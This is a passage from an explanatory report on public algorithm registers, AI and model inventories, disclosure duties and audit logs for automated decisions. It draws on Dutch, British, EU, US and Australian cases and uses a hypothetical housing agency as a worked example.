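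The cities hoped that people would trust public software more if they could see what it did. The philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote approvingly about the two registers that year. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen objected in a 2021 reply, *Dutch Comfort*, that the registers covered few systems and presented AI as an ordinary tool of city management, although governments had already harmed people with such software in the welfare state. They warned that the result could be "ethics theater".

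The Netherlands has the best evidence on whether algorithm registers cover the systems that matter. It opened a national register in December 2022, and several public bodies have since checked what is missing from it.

### What an entry contains

One entry in the Algorithm Register describes a program that removes names from documents. Some of its fields read as follows.

| Field | What the entry contains |
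|---|---|
| Description | The program finds the names of people and companies in text files, such as emails, and filters them out |
| Publication category | Other algorithms |
| Impact assessment | Not filled in |
| Status | In use |
| Last change | 7 January 2026 |

The government's publication standard also has fields for information such as the algorithm's purpose, its legal basis and people's role in the process. An organization that filled in every field carefully would partly answer the questions about the rule and the authority behind it. The standard covers results in much less detail, such as how many people lost a benefit or won an appeal.

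The organization that uses the algorithm normally writes the entry itself. According to the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid), an organization first makes an inventory of all its algorithms and AI systems, then decides which belong in the register, giving priority to high-risk AI. Staff then write, check and publish the descriptions. If the organization overlooks a system in its inventory, that system can't get into the register.

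Outside checks come later, if at all. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the central government's audit service examined 37 entries from ten national organizations. The organizations had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of the substantive fields did not follow the standard. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries. Organizations were supposed to weigh the pros and cons under "considerations", but they usually listed only the pros. The auditors thought outsiders could not understand about a third of the entries.

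An empty field can mean that nobody did an assessment, that the law did not require one, or that someone did one and forgot to record it. The second explanation is plausible for the program that removes names but would be worrying for a fraud model.

The date an entry was last changed doesn't show whether the entry is still correct, because someone may have fixed a spelling mistake and left an outdated claim in place. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still contained an outdated claim after the city had shelved the model.

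### How much of the government's AI is in the register

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reported on the AI systems of 70 central government organizations. The organizations listed 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the algorithm register. For more than half of the systems, the organizations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations.

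The 5% figure understates how complete the register was, because registration was voluntary and the government mainly wanted entries for systems with a substantial effect on people. Of the 433 systems, 167 were still experiments and organizations had terminated another 141, which leaves about 125. If all 22 registered systems were among those, the register covered about 18% of them. About two-thirds of all 433 systems chiefly served internal processes, such as converting speech to text. If the same was true of the 125, only about 42 directly affected citizens or businesses, and the 22 entries could have covered about half of them at most.

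These are upper limits, since some of the registered systems may have been experiments or internal tools. The Netherlands Court of Audit's slides on the study, *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), explain that the organizations supplied the figures themselves and that the figures left out systems for military or national security purposes. The audit would also have missed any system that an organization did not know it had.

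The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority that also investigated the childcare benefits model, made a similar comparison a year later in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). Ministries had identified 370 systems while preparing for the EU's AI Act. They and their agencies had 199 entries in the register in July 2025 and 232 by late November. The number of unregistered systems is probably higher than the difference of 138, because the register also accepts algorithms that are not AI, so some of the 232 entries may not be among the 370 systems. However, ministries did not have to register all 370.

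The authority rated progress on registration "insufficient" and pointed out that many municipalities had registered no algorithms. It also found that algorithms used by some large but little-known partnerships between public bodies were still too hard to trace.

### What the register holds now

The register has grown quickly. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* counted 109 entries at the launch and 291 in February 2024. On 5 June 2026, the register had 1,450 entries from a group of 513 affiliated organizations, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. But roughly four in ten of the 342 municipalities on the dashboard had published none, including cities as large as Maastricht and Zwolle.

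A municipality without entries may still use algorithms. It may have none that it thinks worth describing, or it may not have looked. The dashboard shows a zero in both cases, so readers can't tell which is true.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much the public can learn. If 50 municipalities buy the same program for removing names from documents and each registers it, the register gains 50 entries but readers learn about one program. Such duplicates may explain some of the growth. The authority found that almost 20% of the entries that organizations added or changed between June and December 2025 concerned secure email or anonymizing documents, while only 15% concerned municipalities' core tasks in welfare and care.

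The register includes some important systems. The authority praised the police for registering two, CATCH and CAS, and the child protection board for registering one that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. In June 2026 the register had 41 entries for high-risk AI systems, 653 for "impactful algorithms" and 757 for other algorithms. Automated risk selection, the kind of software behind the childcare benefits scandal, belongs in the "impactful" category, according to an answer to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

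The agency at the centre of that scandal still uses an unregistered algorithm. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency story based on reporting by the Volkskrant newspaper, describes software that since 2022 has picked out parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency uses it to offer them a personal adviser before they get into debt, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit found that colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents.

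These parents could have learned from a register entry that an algorithm might have selected them. The entry would have included a warning about the notes only if the agency had recognized the problem and chosen to record it. The Court of Audit found the problem without an entry, by examining the agency.

### The incentive to call a system low risk

Organizations rate the risk of their own systems, and under the AI Act a high-risk system has to meet requirements that a minimal-risk system doesn't. Ewout Irrgang, the vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, said that this gives organizations "an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk". In the 2024 study, organizations had classified most of their systems as minimal risk.

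The incentive to underrate risk doesn't prove that any organization did so. Most of the systems served internal processes, so many of the low ratings were probably right. The Court's slides quote one organization that had provisionally labeled relatively simple AI, and AI without external effects, as minimal risk, and advanced image and text processing as limited risk. It expected to reclassify some systems when it did the formal assessment. This organization seems to have used technical complexity as a rough substitute for risk, which can lead to wrong ratings even when nobody is trying to avoid obligations. Michigan's fraud system, for example, would have counted as simple because it consisted of if-then rules, but its decisions led to people losing their tax refunds.

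A second way to avoid the heavier requirements is to say that a system is not AI. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (March 2026) reported that the data protection authority had found that organizations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms. The Dutch register accepts both, so a mislabeled system can still appear there, but perhaps in a category that few people look at.

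Suppose the hypothetical housing agency has to classify its risk score. The data scientists describe it as a tool that helps officers choose files, so it could pass for an internal aid. If they knew that a score of 85 leads to 240 closed claims a month, they would have to give it a much higher rating. An agency can therefore underrate a system in good faith when the people classifying it don't know how other teams use its output.

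### Why registration is still voluntary

The Dutch parliament has pressed the government about the register for years. In March 2024 an MP asked for a list of all ministry algorithms that might be illegal. The government postponed its reply in July, and the letter of postponement was on the agenda of a committee debate in January 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025). The register could not have supplied the list because it was far from complete, though the delay does not prove that ministries lacked the information.

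The cabinet responded to the data protection authority's criticism in August 2025 with a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The junior interior minister said in the letter that central government organizations had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. Ministries had also recently sent parliament their plans for registering impactful algorithms. The economics ministry set a modest target. It wanted every organization under it to finish its inventory by the end of 2025 and to publish all its high-risk systems and at least one impactful algorithm, if it had any, by then (Ministerie van EZ).

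The minister also promised to consider a legal duty to register algorithms. In a second letter, dated 9 September, the minister decided against one for now, arguing that existing agreements and shared standards that auditors can check would get government bodies to register their algorithms (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties).

The audit service's later findings weaken this argument. Gemeente.nu reports that six of the eight organizations the service studied barely knew the government's algorithm framework, which was supposed to be the basis for those standards. The people who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. The data protection authority still wants a legal duty to publish, and notes that the government's plans for one date from 2022. It thinks a duty would increase the number of entries and improve their quality. The increase seems more certain than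 the improvement, because an organization can comply by filling in the fields badly.

In early 2024, Andries Kok of the Dutch association of municipalities argued that before imposing a duty, the legislature should be clear about the duty's purpose and find out whether municipalities could meet it. The authority also observes that smaller organizations often lack the staff to manage new technology well. Limiting the duty to systems that affect decisions about people would answer part of Kok's objection, but it would depend on organizations classifying their systems correctly.

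### The British standard

The United Kingdom's version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, has been mandatory for central government departments since February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

A British record has a short summary for general readers and a longer part for specialists. The longer part covers how the tool fits into the wider process, how often people use it, what the human reviewer does and how someone can appeal. These fields describe a decision more closely than a general account of the software does. A department might need to consult several teams to describe how a score leads to an outcome.

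Making the standard mandatory did not fill the register quickly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January of that year, almost a year after the duty began. The committee considered this pace slow and a threat to public trust. The British duty came from government policy, not statute, so it doesn't show what a legal duty with penalties would achieve.

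### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act creates an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, separate from the one that collects platforms' moderation decisions. It covers uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and selecting job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, registers it before putting it on the market. A public authority that uses such a system must also register its use, but a private bank generally doesn't have to. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

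The act as adopted in 2024 also includes a check on providers' incentive to understate the risk of their systems. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though the system falls within one of the listed areas, must register that conclusion. Regulators and journalists can then look for doubtful exemptions.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone parts of the act and drop the duty to register exempted systems. The authority puts the proposed delay at one to one and a half years. Early in 2026 it expected the requirements for high-risk systems to take effect in 2026 or 2027, depending on the negotiations, and criticized the delay because companies would feel less urgency to prepare. The case for dropping the exemption entries is that it would save providers effort on systems with narrow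 tasks, but outsiders would then find it much harder to notice when a provider had classified its system too favourably.

The database will also omit much simple rule-based software, because the act applies to AI systems and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The boundary is disputed. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, whose findings the authority summarizes, warns that even systems that look simple may fall under the act. The Dutch national register covers more of this rule-based software.

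### Informing the public and informing the organization

Public registers mainly serve people outside the government. In 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that registration first of all makes it clear that an algorithm exists (Tweede Kamer). That summer, researchers for the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch register, interviewed 50 people about it. They listed citizens, journalists and supervisory bodies among its user groups. They also listed government organizations, but as the parties that supply the entries.

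Two years later the interior ministry wrote that the register was increasingly useful to governments, supervisors and researchers. One municipality can use it to see what another has tried. The data protection authority goes further and calls an overview of the algorithms in use a basic condition for democratic control (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It observes that algorithms, and therefore their developers, increasingly determine how agencies use the discretion the law gives them. A city council can't debate that shift if it doesn't know where it has happened.

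An organization can publish many register entries and still lack an overview of its algorithms. Amsterdam had been running a register for more than three years, and had more entries in the national register than any other municipality, when its own audit office criticized the city. Gemeente.nu reports that Amsterdam did not have a good picture of which algorithms it used and had properly examined only one of them for fairness.

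Purchased software is a particular weakness of registers. Five of the ten organizations in the audit service's study had no process for registering algorithms they bought, and two called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should write the entry. As with SCHUFA and its clients, the supplier may know how the software works while only the buyer knows what happens to people as a result, so an entry written by just one of them could leave out part of the decision process.

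The Dutch tax administration has more than a hundred models for selecting tax returns and other cases for checks, according to the country's data protection authority. When the authority investigated these models in 2025, it was unknown for some whether a person took part in the process. Staff had based many of the selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded their reasons. A register could list all these models by name and still leave open whether software was making the decisions.

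There is little public evidence that compiling a register has led an organization to discover, change or stop a system. Amsterdam gave up Smart Check because of a pilot, not its register entry. The closest example of a discovery may be the ministries' search for AI systems, which found 370 when the register had 199, though staff may have known about all of them. If writing entries does uncover forgotten systems, that probably happens during the inventory, before anything is published.

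One organization in the audit service's study has a practice that looks more promising. It records who is responsible for each algorithm, instead of assigning responsibility only at the organizational level. This takes more work, but it gives a journalist or a colleague in another department someone to ask.

### Which earlier errors a complete register would have exposed

Even a complete government register would leave out several of the earlier cases. Wells Fargo and Facebook are private companies, and national registers and the AI Act generally exempt military software such as Lavender and the Maven Smart System. SCHUFA's score could appear in the EU database because the act covers assessments of creditworthiness, but the entry could still omit the lender's threshold, which OQ would have needed to understand her refusal. No one would have thought to register the template letter that misled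 Joseph Pintarich.

An accurate register entry in Michigan would have disclosed in 2013 that software could find unemployment claimants guilty of fraud without an official's involvement. Lawyers for the unemployed could then have objected before the state seized the first tax refunds. The entry would not have shown that most of the fraud findings were wrong.

It is harder to judge whether a register would have exposed the Dutch childcare benefits model's use of nationality. An entry listing every indicator would have revealed it and probably caused an outcry. But the department that would have written the entry told its regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select applicants, and it could have published the same false statement. Publishing it would have been somewhat riskier than putting it in a letter to the regulator, because a staff member who knew the scorecard might have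 seen it and objected.

A register might have helped most with Australia's cancelled payments, where the mistake lay in a simple rule and its legal basis. If an entry had stated that the system cancels a payment under section 42AF(2) after a third failure without a reasonable excuse, then from April 2022 any welfare lawyer could have seen the conflict by comparing the entry with the amended act. Unlike the two agencies, advocacy groups already distrusted the automatic penalties and had a reason to check, but they would have needed to know exactly what the software did.

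## Inventories of systems, models and decisions

Before an organization can describe a system in a public register, someone has to notice the system and add it to an internal list. Many banks and government agencies keep a system inventory, which lists the automated systems or models they use. A decision inventory lists the decisions an organization makes and notes which ones software makes or influences. The two inventories can describe the same office so differently that a problem appears in only one of them.

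### One system, four decisions

The hypothetical housing agency's system inventory would have a single line for its risk score.

| System | Purpose | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims risk score | Helps officers choose files to check | Data science team | In use |

The data scientists would consider this line accurate. Someone compiling a decision inventory would instead ask every team what it decides about claimants and how it decides. The result might look like this.

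| Decision | Legal basis | Owner | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment and ask for documents | Statutory power to request evidence | Head of claims | Full, at a score of 85 or more |
| Close a claim if no documents arrive | An officer "may" close it | None named | Full, after 14 days |
| Refuse repayment by instalments | Internal debt policy | Head of collections | Staff follow the score, from 80 |
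| Rule on an appeal | Statutory right of appeal | Head of appeals | None |

The second row has no owner, and its full automation conflicts with the "may" in the statute.

The third row comes from the debt collectors, who are undeclared consumers of the score. They don't run a system, so they would not have reported one. But they would probably mention the score if someone asked how they decide who may pay by instalments.

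The fourth row involves no software, but the agency can update that row if it later buys a tool that drafts appeal rulings.

A decision inventory depends on honest and accurate answers. A manager who describes the official procedure might say that officers close claims, even if the software closes some of them, so the person compiling the list should also follow a few real cases from start to finish. It can also be unclear what counts as a single decision. For example, holding a payment and asking for documents could count as one decision or two.

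### The 2011 guidance on bank models

US bank supervisors have long dealt with lists of models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the general guidance on model risk that bankers call SR 11-7, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

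The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a crisis, and too few independent people had questioned the models. According to the piece, each model under SR 11-7 had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. The guidance was officially non-binding, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later concluded that it counted as a rule under US law.

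SR 11-7 was in force for seven of the eight years in which Wells Fargo's mortgage tool made its errors. The guidance may have prevented other mistakes, but a bank could be subject to the best-known standard for managing models and still not notice for years that one of its tools was using the wrong attorneys' fees.

### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They describe keeping an inventory as "common industry practice" and say an effective one has enough information to understand the models' risks, both individually and together.

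The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software, which always gives the same result for the same input, unless it is based on such theories. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-changing to cover. A hypothetical lender could apply the definition to its own software as follows.

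| Software | Covered as a model? |
|---|---|
| Scorecard that estimates each applicant's chance of default | Yes |
| Rule that refuses everyone below a threshold | Probably not, taken on its own |
| Spreadsheet that adds up a borrower's debts and fees | No |
| Generative AI that summarizes applications for loan officers | No |
| AI agent that asks for missing documents and closes incomplete applications | No |

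The rule and the agent are more likely than the scorecard to be missing from the list, even though they determine what happens to applicants and the scorecard only ranks them.

The exclusions make sense for the supervisors' purpose, which is to limit financial losses and errors caused by models. A fixed rule makes no estimate that a statistician could test, and fully validating every spreadsheet would waste a lot of time. The supervisors also expect a bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools, and the bank can still list them. The OCC has said the supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

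An American Banker contributor accepts that the old framework suited large language models badly, but objects that the supervisors did not replace it. The contributor asks whether a bank could list every AI tool its staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts, and name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. Agents are harder to list than scorecards because one agent's output can become another's input. A bank might list each agent correctly and still have no entry for the decision they produce together.

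### How well British financial firms understand their AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, gives some idea of how well firms understand the AI they use. It received 118 responses, 50 of them from UK banks. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the technology, and 34% said they had a complete one.

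Firms mainly attributed the gap to models from outside suppliers. A third of all AI uses came from suppliers, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. Firms also expected "hidden" models, which are embedded in other products, to be among the fastest-growing risks over the next three years. For example, a bank might buy software for handling complaints and later receive an update that uses a new model to rank them. If the bank's inventory depends on staff reporting new purchases, the update would give nobody a reason to add the model.

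The 46% figure is only indirect evidence about lost decisions, because a firm can know exactly what it uses an opaque model for. The questions about responsibility are more relevant. Although 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their overall approach to it, most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable, which could make it hard to find the person who can change a particular rule.

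Firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% figure would probably be higher if it included uses in which staff almost always accept the output. Like the Dutch agencies, the firms rated their own uses, and they rated 62% as having low materiality. The survey is two years old and may understate current use, since firms expected their median number of AI uses to rise from 9 to 21 within three years.

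### The US government's list of AI uses

American federal agencies have to list their AI by use case. The result is somewhere between a list of systems and a list of decisions. For fiscal year 2022, 20 of 23 civilian agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, such as analyzing camera and radar data to identify activity at the border, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Only about 200 were already in operation.

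GAO found that only five of the 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some entries left out whether the agency was using the AI yet. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security supplied a newer inventory in March 2024, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

The total of 1,200 excludes the Department of Defense, which GAO left out of this audit because it had recently reported on the department's AI separately. Because the inventory covers only AI, it would also omit simple if-then software like Michigan's, unless an agency interpreted "AI" broadly.

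### The New South Wales survey

The Ombudsman of New South Wales (NSW), who handles complaints about the state's public bodies, commissioned a broader list. The list covered systems that use simple rules as well as those that use AI, and included systems that only advise an official. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues surveyed departments, agencies and local councils until October 2023 for *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (2024).

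| | Contacted or eligible | Replied | Systems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments and agencies | 206 | 77 | 136 |
| Local councils | 128 | 35 | 77 |

Agencies later reported more systems, bringing the published list to 275 in use or planned, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*. iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* reports that a search of procurement records, websites and other public information found another 702 potential systems. Some of these may not qualify, but the survey probably missed many systems.

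Weatherall and colleagues call their work "a mapping, not a counting". A large database that supports several automated functions could count as one system or many, so they recorded systems as the officials defined them. One system could also have several purposes. Councils can use the same cameras to manage parking more efficiently and to enforce parking restrictions, two uses that affect drivers very differently.

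The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) explains why agencies struggled to report their automated systems. Few departments appeared to have a single unit that could see all their systems, and for many, listing them was "never-before-attempted". Some officials wrongly assumed that a system did not count if a person took part at some point. Others worried that publishing even a system's name could create a security risk.

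iTnews describes a smaller follow-up survey of 26 organizations that asked about authority. Ten based their systems on legislation, twelve on internal policies and procedures, and two on ministerial directions or guidelines. One had no explicit authorization. Only nine confirmed that legal experts had been on the design team.

An internal policy may be enough for a chatbot that explains leave entitlements, but not for software that takes people's money. Revenue NSW, the state's debt agency, used automation to issue orders that took money from debtors' bank accounts, and the Ombudsman found that this use amounted to maladministration.

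In some agencies, the survey started conversations about automation between IT, legal, governance and operational staff who had not been in touch before, a benefit the Ombudsman had not expected. The hypothetical housing agency's four teams need the same kind of conversation. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since the Ombudsman commissioned the survey and gives no example of an agency that corrected a decision as a result.

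### Australia's duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, an Australian law will require many organizations to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. It covers federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some others. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), sets out the wording in OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty applies if three conditions are met:

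1. The organization has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, for better or worse.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information these programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone, and which kinds they substantially contribute to.

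In OAIC's example of the first condition, a spreadsheet meets it if a formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline and staff rely heavily on the scores to choose whom to help first, but not if the formula only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth. The US bank guidance would probably exclude both spreadsheets from its definition of a model.

The duty falls on the organization that arranged for the program to contribute to the decision, often the buyer rather than the software company. An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants therefore has to find out what the tool does. A manager's approval does not automatically exempt a decision. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, which explains OAIC's September guidance, it matters how much the person relies on the program and whether they can override it.

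The disclosure can be short. The housing agency might write that it uses details of income and household members to decide whether to hold or close claims, and that programs make both decisions without staff. The policy would not need to include the threshold, the legal basis or the 240 closures a month. The law exempts commercially confidential information and gives people no right to be notified that a program made a decision, to contest the decision or to request more information. Western Australia's law, which started in July 2026, requires the bodies it regulates to notify people and let them request human intervention.

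Still, an organization has to know what decisions it makes to write even this much accurately. *The 2026 Automated Decision-Making Rules Will Expose Governance Gaps*, an essay on the duty, says that companies' process diagrams usually assign each decision to a department or job title without showing whether a person or a system makes it. It recommends starting with every consequential decision and tracing which parts are automated. The law firm Allens instead advises starting from the programs, including those of suppliers (*Automated decision making transparency*, 2026). Starting from programs is probably quicker, but starting from decisions makes it easier to find an old spreadsheet that nobody thinks of as a system.

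Organizations could also publish something vague instead of doing this work. In October 2025, the OAIC checked what 23 federal agencies with statutory permission to automate decisions had published under freedom of information law. Four (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions. Outside sources suggested that another two did, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 did. Some of the 17 may never have used the permission.

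Penalties could discourage vague or missing statements. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) puts the maximum at A$66,000 for a policy that lacks required content, even if nobody complains or suffers harm. OAIC checked the privacy policies of about 60 organizations in 2026 and found a significant proportion deficient. On 3 December, it issued infringement and compliance notices under its new powers for the first time (OAIC, 2026). A regulator can easily see that a policy has no statement about automated decisions, but would find it much harder to tell from outside that a statement omits a decision.

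### The cost of keeping a list current

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as someone finishes it. In the months between the NSW survey and its publication, agencies dropped some planned systems and launched others. Suppose an agency lists 300 decisions and each entry has a 10% chance of becoming wrong in any year. If nobody updates the list, about 81 entries (27%) will be wrong after three years.

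If checking an entry takes two hours, reviewing a list of 300 decisions every year would take 600 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. Reviewing a system inventory with 60 entries would take 120 hours. This difference may partly explain why organizations prefer to list systems. Two hours is a guess, though, and a complicated decision could take days to check.

An agency can reduce the work of reviewing its inventory by checking the entries for the most serious decisions every year and the rest less often. It can also check entries whenever a statute changes, a new software version comes out or a supplier updates a product. Checks after a change in the law require a legal reference in each entry. Australia's employment department had not consistently recorded these references for its more than 370 business rules.

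The agency could check whether the upkeep is working by comparing a random sample of entries with recent cases. If 27% of the entries were wrong, a sample of 30 should reveal about eight errors. Someone also has to be responsible for fixing the errors. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that organizations identify a responsible officer or team, both internally and in public.

### Which earlier problems each list would have caught

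The following comparison assumes that each organization had kept a careful and current list.

| Case | System inventory | Decision inventory |
|---|---|---|
| A lender using SCHUFA's score | Would show that it buys the score | Could also show the threshold and how often staff depart from it |
| Wells Fargo | Would include the tool but not the wrong fees | The same |
| Michigan | Would include the system, unless the list covered only AI | Would show that software alone could find fraud |
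| Australian job seekers' payments | Would include the system | Would show an automatic cancellation next to a law that says "may" |
| Facebook's police cartoon | Would include the matching bank | Would show that matches are removed automatically, but not the mistaken entry |
| The school in Minab | Would include the Maven Smart System | Would show who approves targets, but not the outdated entry |

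The Australian cancellations are the best argument for listing decisions. A decision inventory would have put what the policy team and the lawyers each knew in one row, but someone would still have had to reread that row after the amendment.

An inventory would have helped less in Michigan, because the agency had chosen its rule knowingly. The agency lacked an error rate, which neither kind of list normally includes. A column for the share of decisions reversed on appeal would have revealed the problem sooner.

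A decision inventory might also have exposed the €3,000 rule that the Dutch benefits department used to refuse repayment by instalments. A list of algorithms would probably omit that rule. An accurate inventory entry would have shown that nobody examined the parent's conduct before refusing. The department used the rule to save time, so the entry would have helped only if someone with other priorities had read it.

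## Audit logs

An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced, and of what people did with the output. An organization needs one to find out why its software refused a particular household's request, because even an accurate inventory entry can show only that the software refuses some people's requests.

### One refusal, field by field

Suppose a household owes the housing agency $900 and asks to repay it in instalments. The debt collectors refuse because the household's risk score is above 80. A complete log record of the refusal could look like this.

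| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 | All four, because rules and laws change |
| Input data | $900 debt, two missed payments, three people in the household | By what rule |
| System version | Risk score 4.1, collections rule 7 | By what rule |
| Score | 83 | By what rule |
| Threshold | 80 or more | By what rule |
| Output | Refuse instalments | Whether the system decides |
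| What the official did | Opened the file at 10:41:58, accepted the output nine seconds later | Whether the system decides |
| Legal basis | Debt policy, section 6, approved by the head of collections | On whose authority |
| Later events | Letter sent 4 March, appeal won 14 April | With what results |

The log should store copies of the input values the software used. Suppose it only links to the household's file, and a clerk later corrects the file because one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake. The file will then show one missed payment, and nobody will be able to reproduce the score of 83. A log without inputs would also hide an error like Wells Fargo's, where the tool applied the right rule to incorrect attorneys' fees.

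A score means little without knowing which version of the software produced it. When the agency's data scientists recalibrated their model, every score fell by ten points, so an 83 after the change indicates a different level of risk than an 83 before it. If the log omits the threshold, the household can learn its score but not how close it came to approval, as happened to OQ after she was refused a loan.

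The system's output and the official's action need separate fields. Otherwise it is hard to calculate how often officials override the system, as it was at Sweden's public employment service. Recording how long the official spends on each file also helps. Spending nine seconds on each of 700 files would be strong evidence that the software decides, though nine seconds on one file proves little because the official may already have known the household.

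Software will probably fill in the legal basis automatically, with the same words on every refusal. The field then records what the agency believed its authority to be when someone set up the system, and that belief may have been wrong. The field is still useful because, if a court strikes down section 6 of the debt policy, the agency can search the log for every refusal that relied on it. The agency needs the last field to count how many refusals it later reversed.

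### Records from before and after the decision

A record like this covers only the decision and what followed. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, recommend keeping records from four stages: commissioning a system, building its model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterward. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the right one. A court can ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant and made the decision themselves. It can often answer these questions without understanding how a model works.

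The housing agency's lawyers approved the score because it was described to them as a tool that only flags files. The commissioning records would include that description, and anyone who compared it with the log of automatic closures would see that the two conflict.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording "what actually occurs" when people use a system, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure. But they advise against recording everything. Huge logs are hard to store and search, and they contain personal details that police or surveillance programs might want. An incomplete record of a problem, though, can lead investigators to examine the wrong part of the process. An organization should therefore first work out who will need to check the system and what they will need to know.

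It is sensible to plan logs around the questions people may later ask, but organizations can plan only for questions that occur to them. Australia's employment department probably would not have logged whether officials had considered sparing a job seeker, because it did not realize that they had to consider it.

Outsiders also have to trust that the organization did not change its rule, or its log, after the fact. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose using cryptography to reduce the need for this trust. In simplified form, the housing agency would do the following:

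1. Before handling any cases, it uses its rule and a random number to compute a short code, which it publishes. The code does not reveal the rule, but the agency cannot later substitute another rule without a mismatch.
2. If someone challenges a refusal, the agency produces a mathematical proof that the original rule, applied to that person's data, gives that result. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals neither the rule nor anyone else's data.

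If the published code stood for a threshold of 80 but the debt collectors had secretly used 70 in one neighbourhood, they could not produce a valid proof for a household there that scored 75. The method might suit a company like SCHUFA, which treats its weights as trade secrets.

A valid proof shows that the agency followed its own rule, but the rule itself may be unlawful. Kroll and colleagues also describe tools for showing that a decision process avoids certain kinds of discrimination. Someone still has to state the legal standard precisely enough for a computer to check it.

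### The AI Act's logging duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organization that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

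The act specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit scoring system, the act does not expressly mention the threshold, the legal basis, or what a reviewer did with the score. Two lenders could therefore log very different amounts and both believe they comply.

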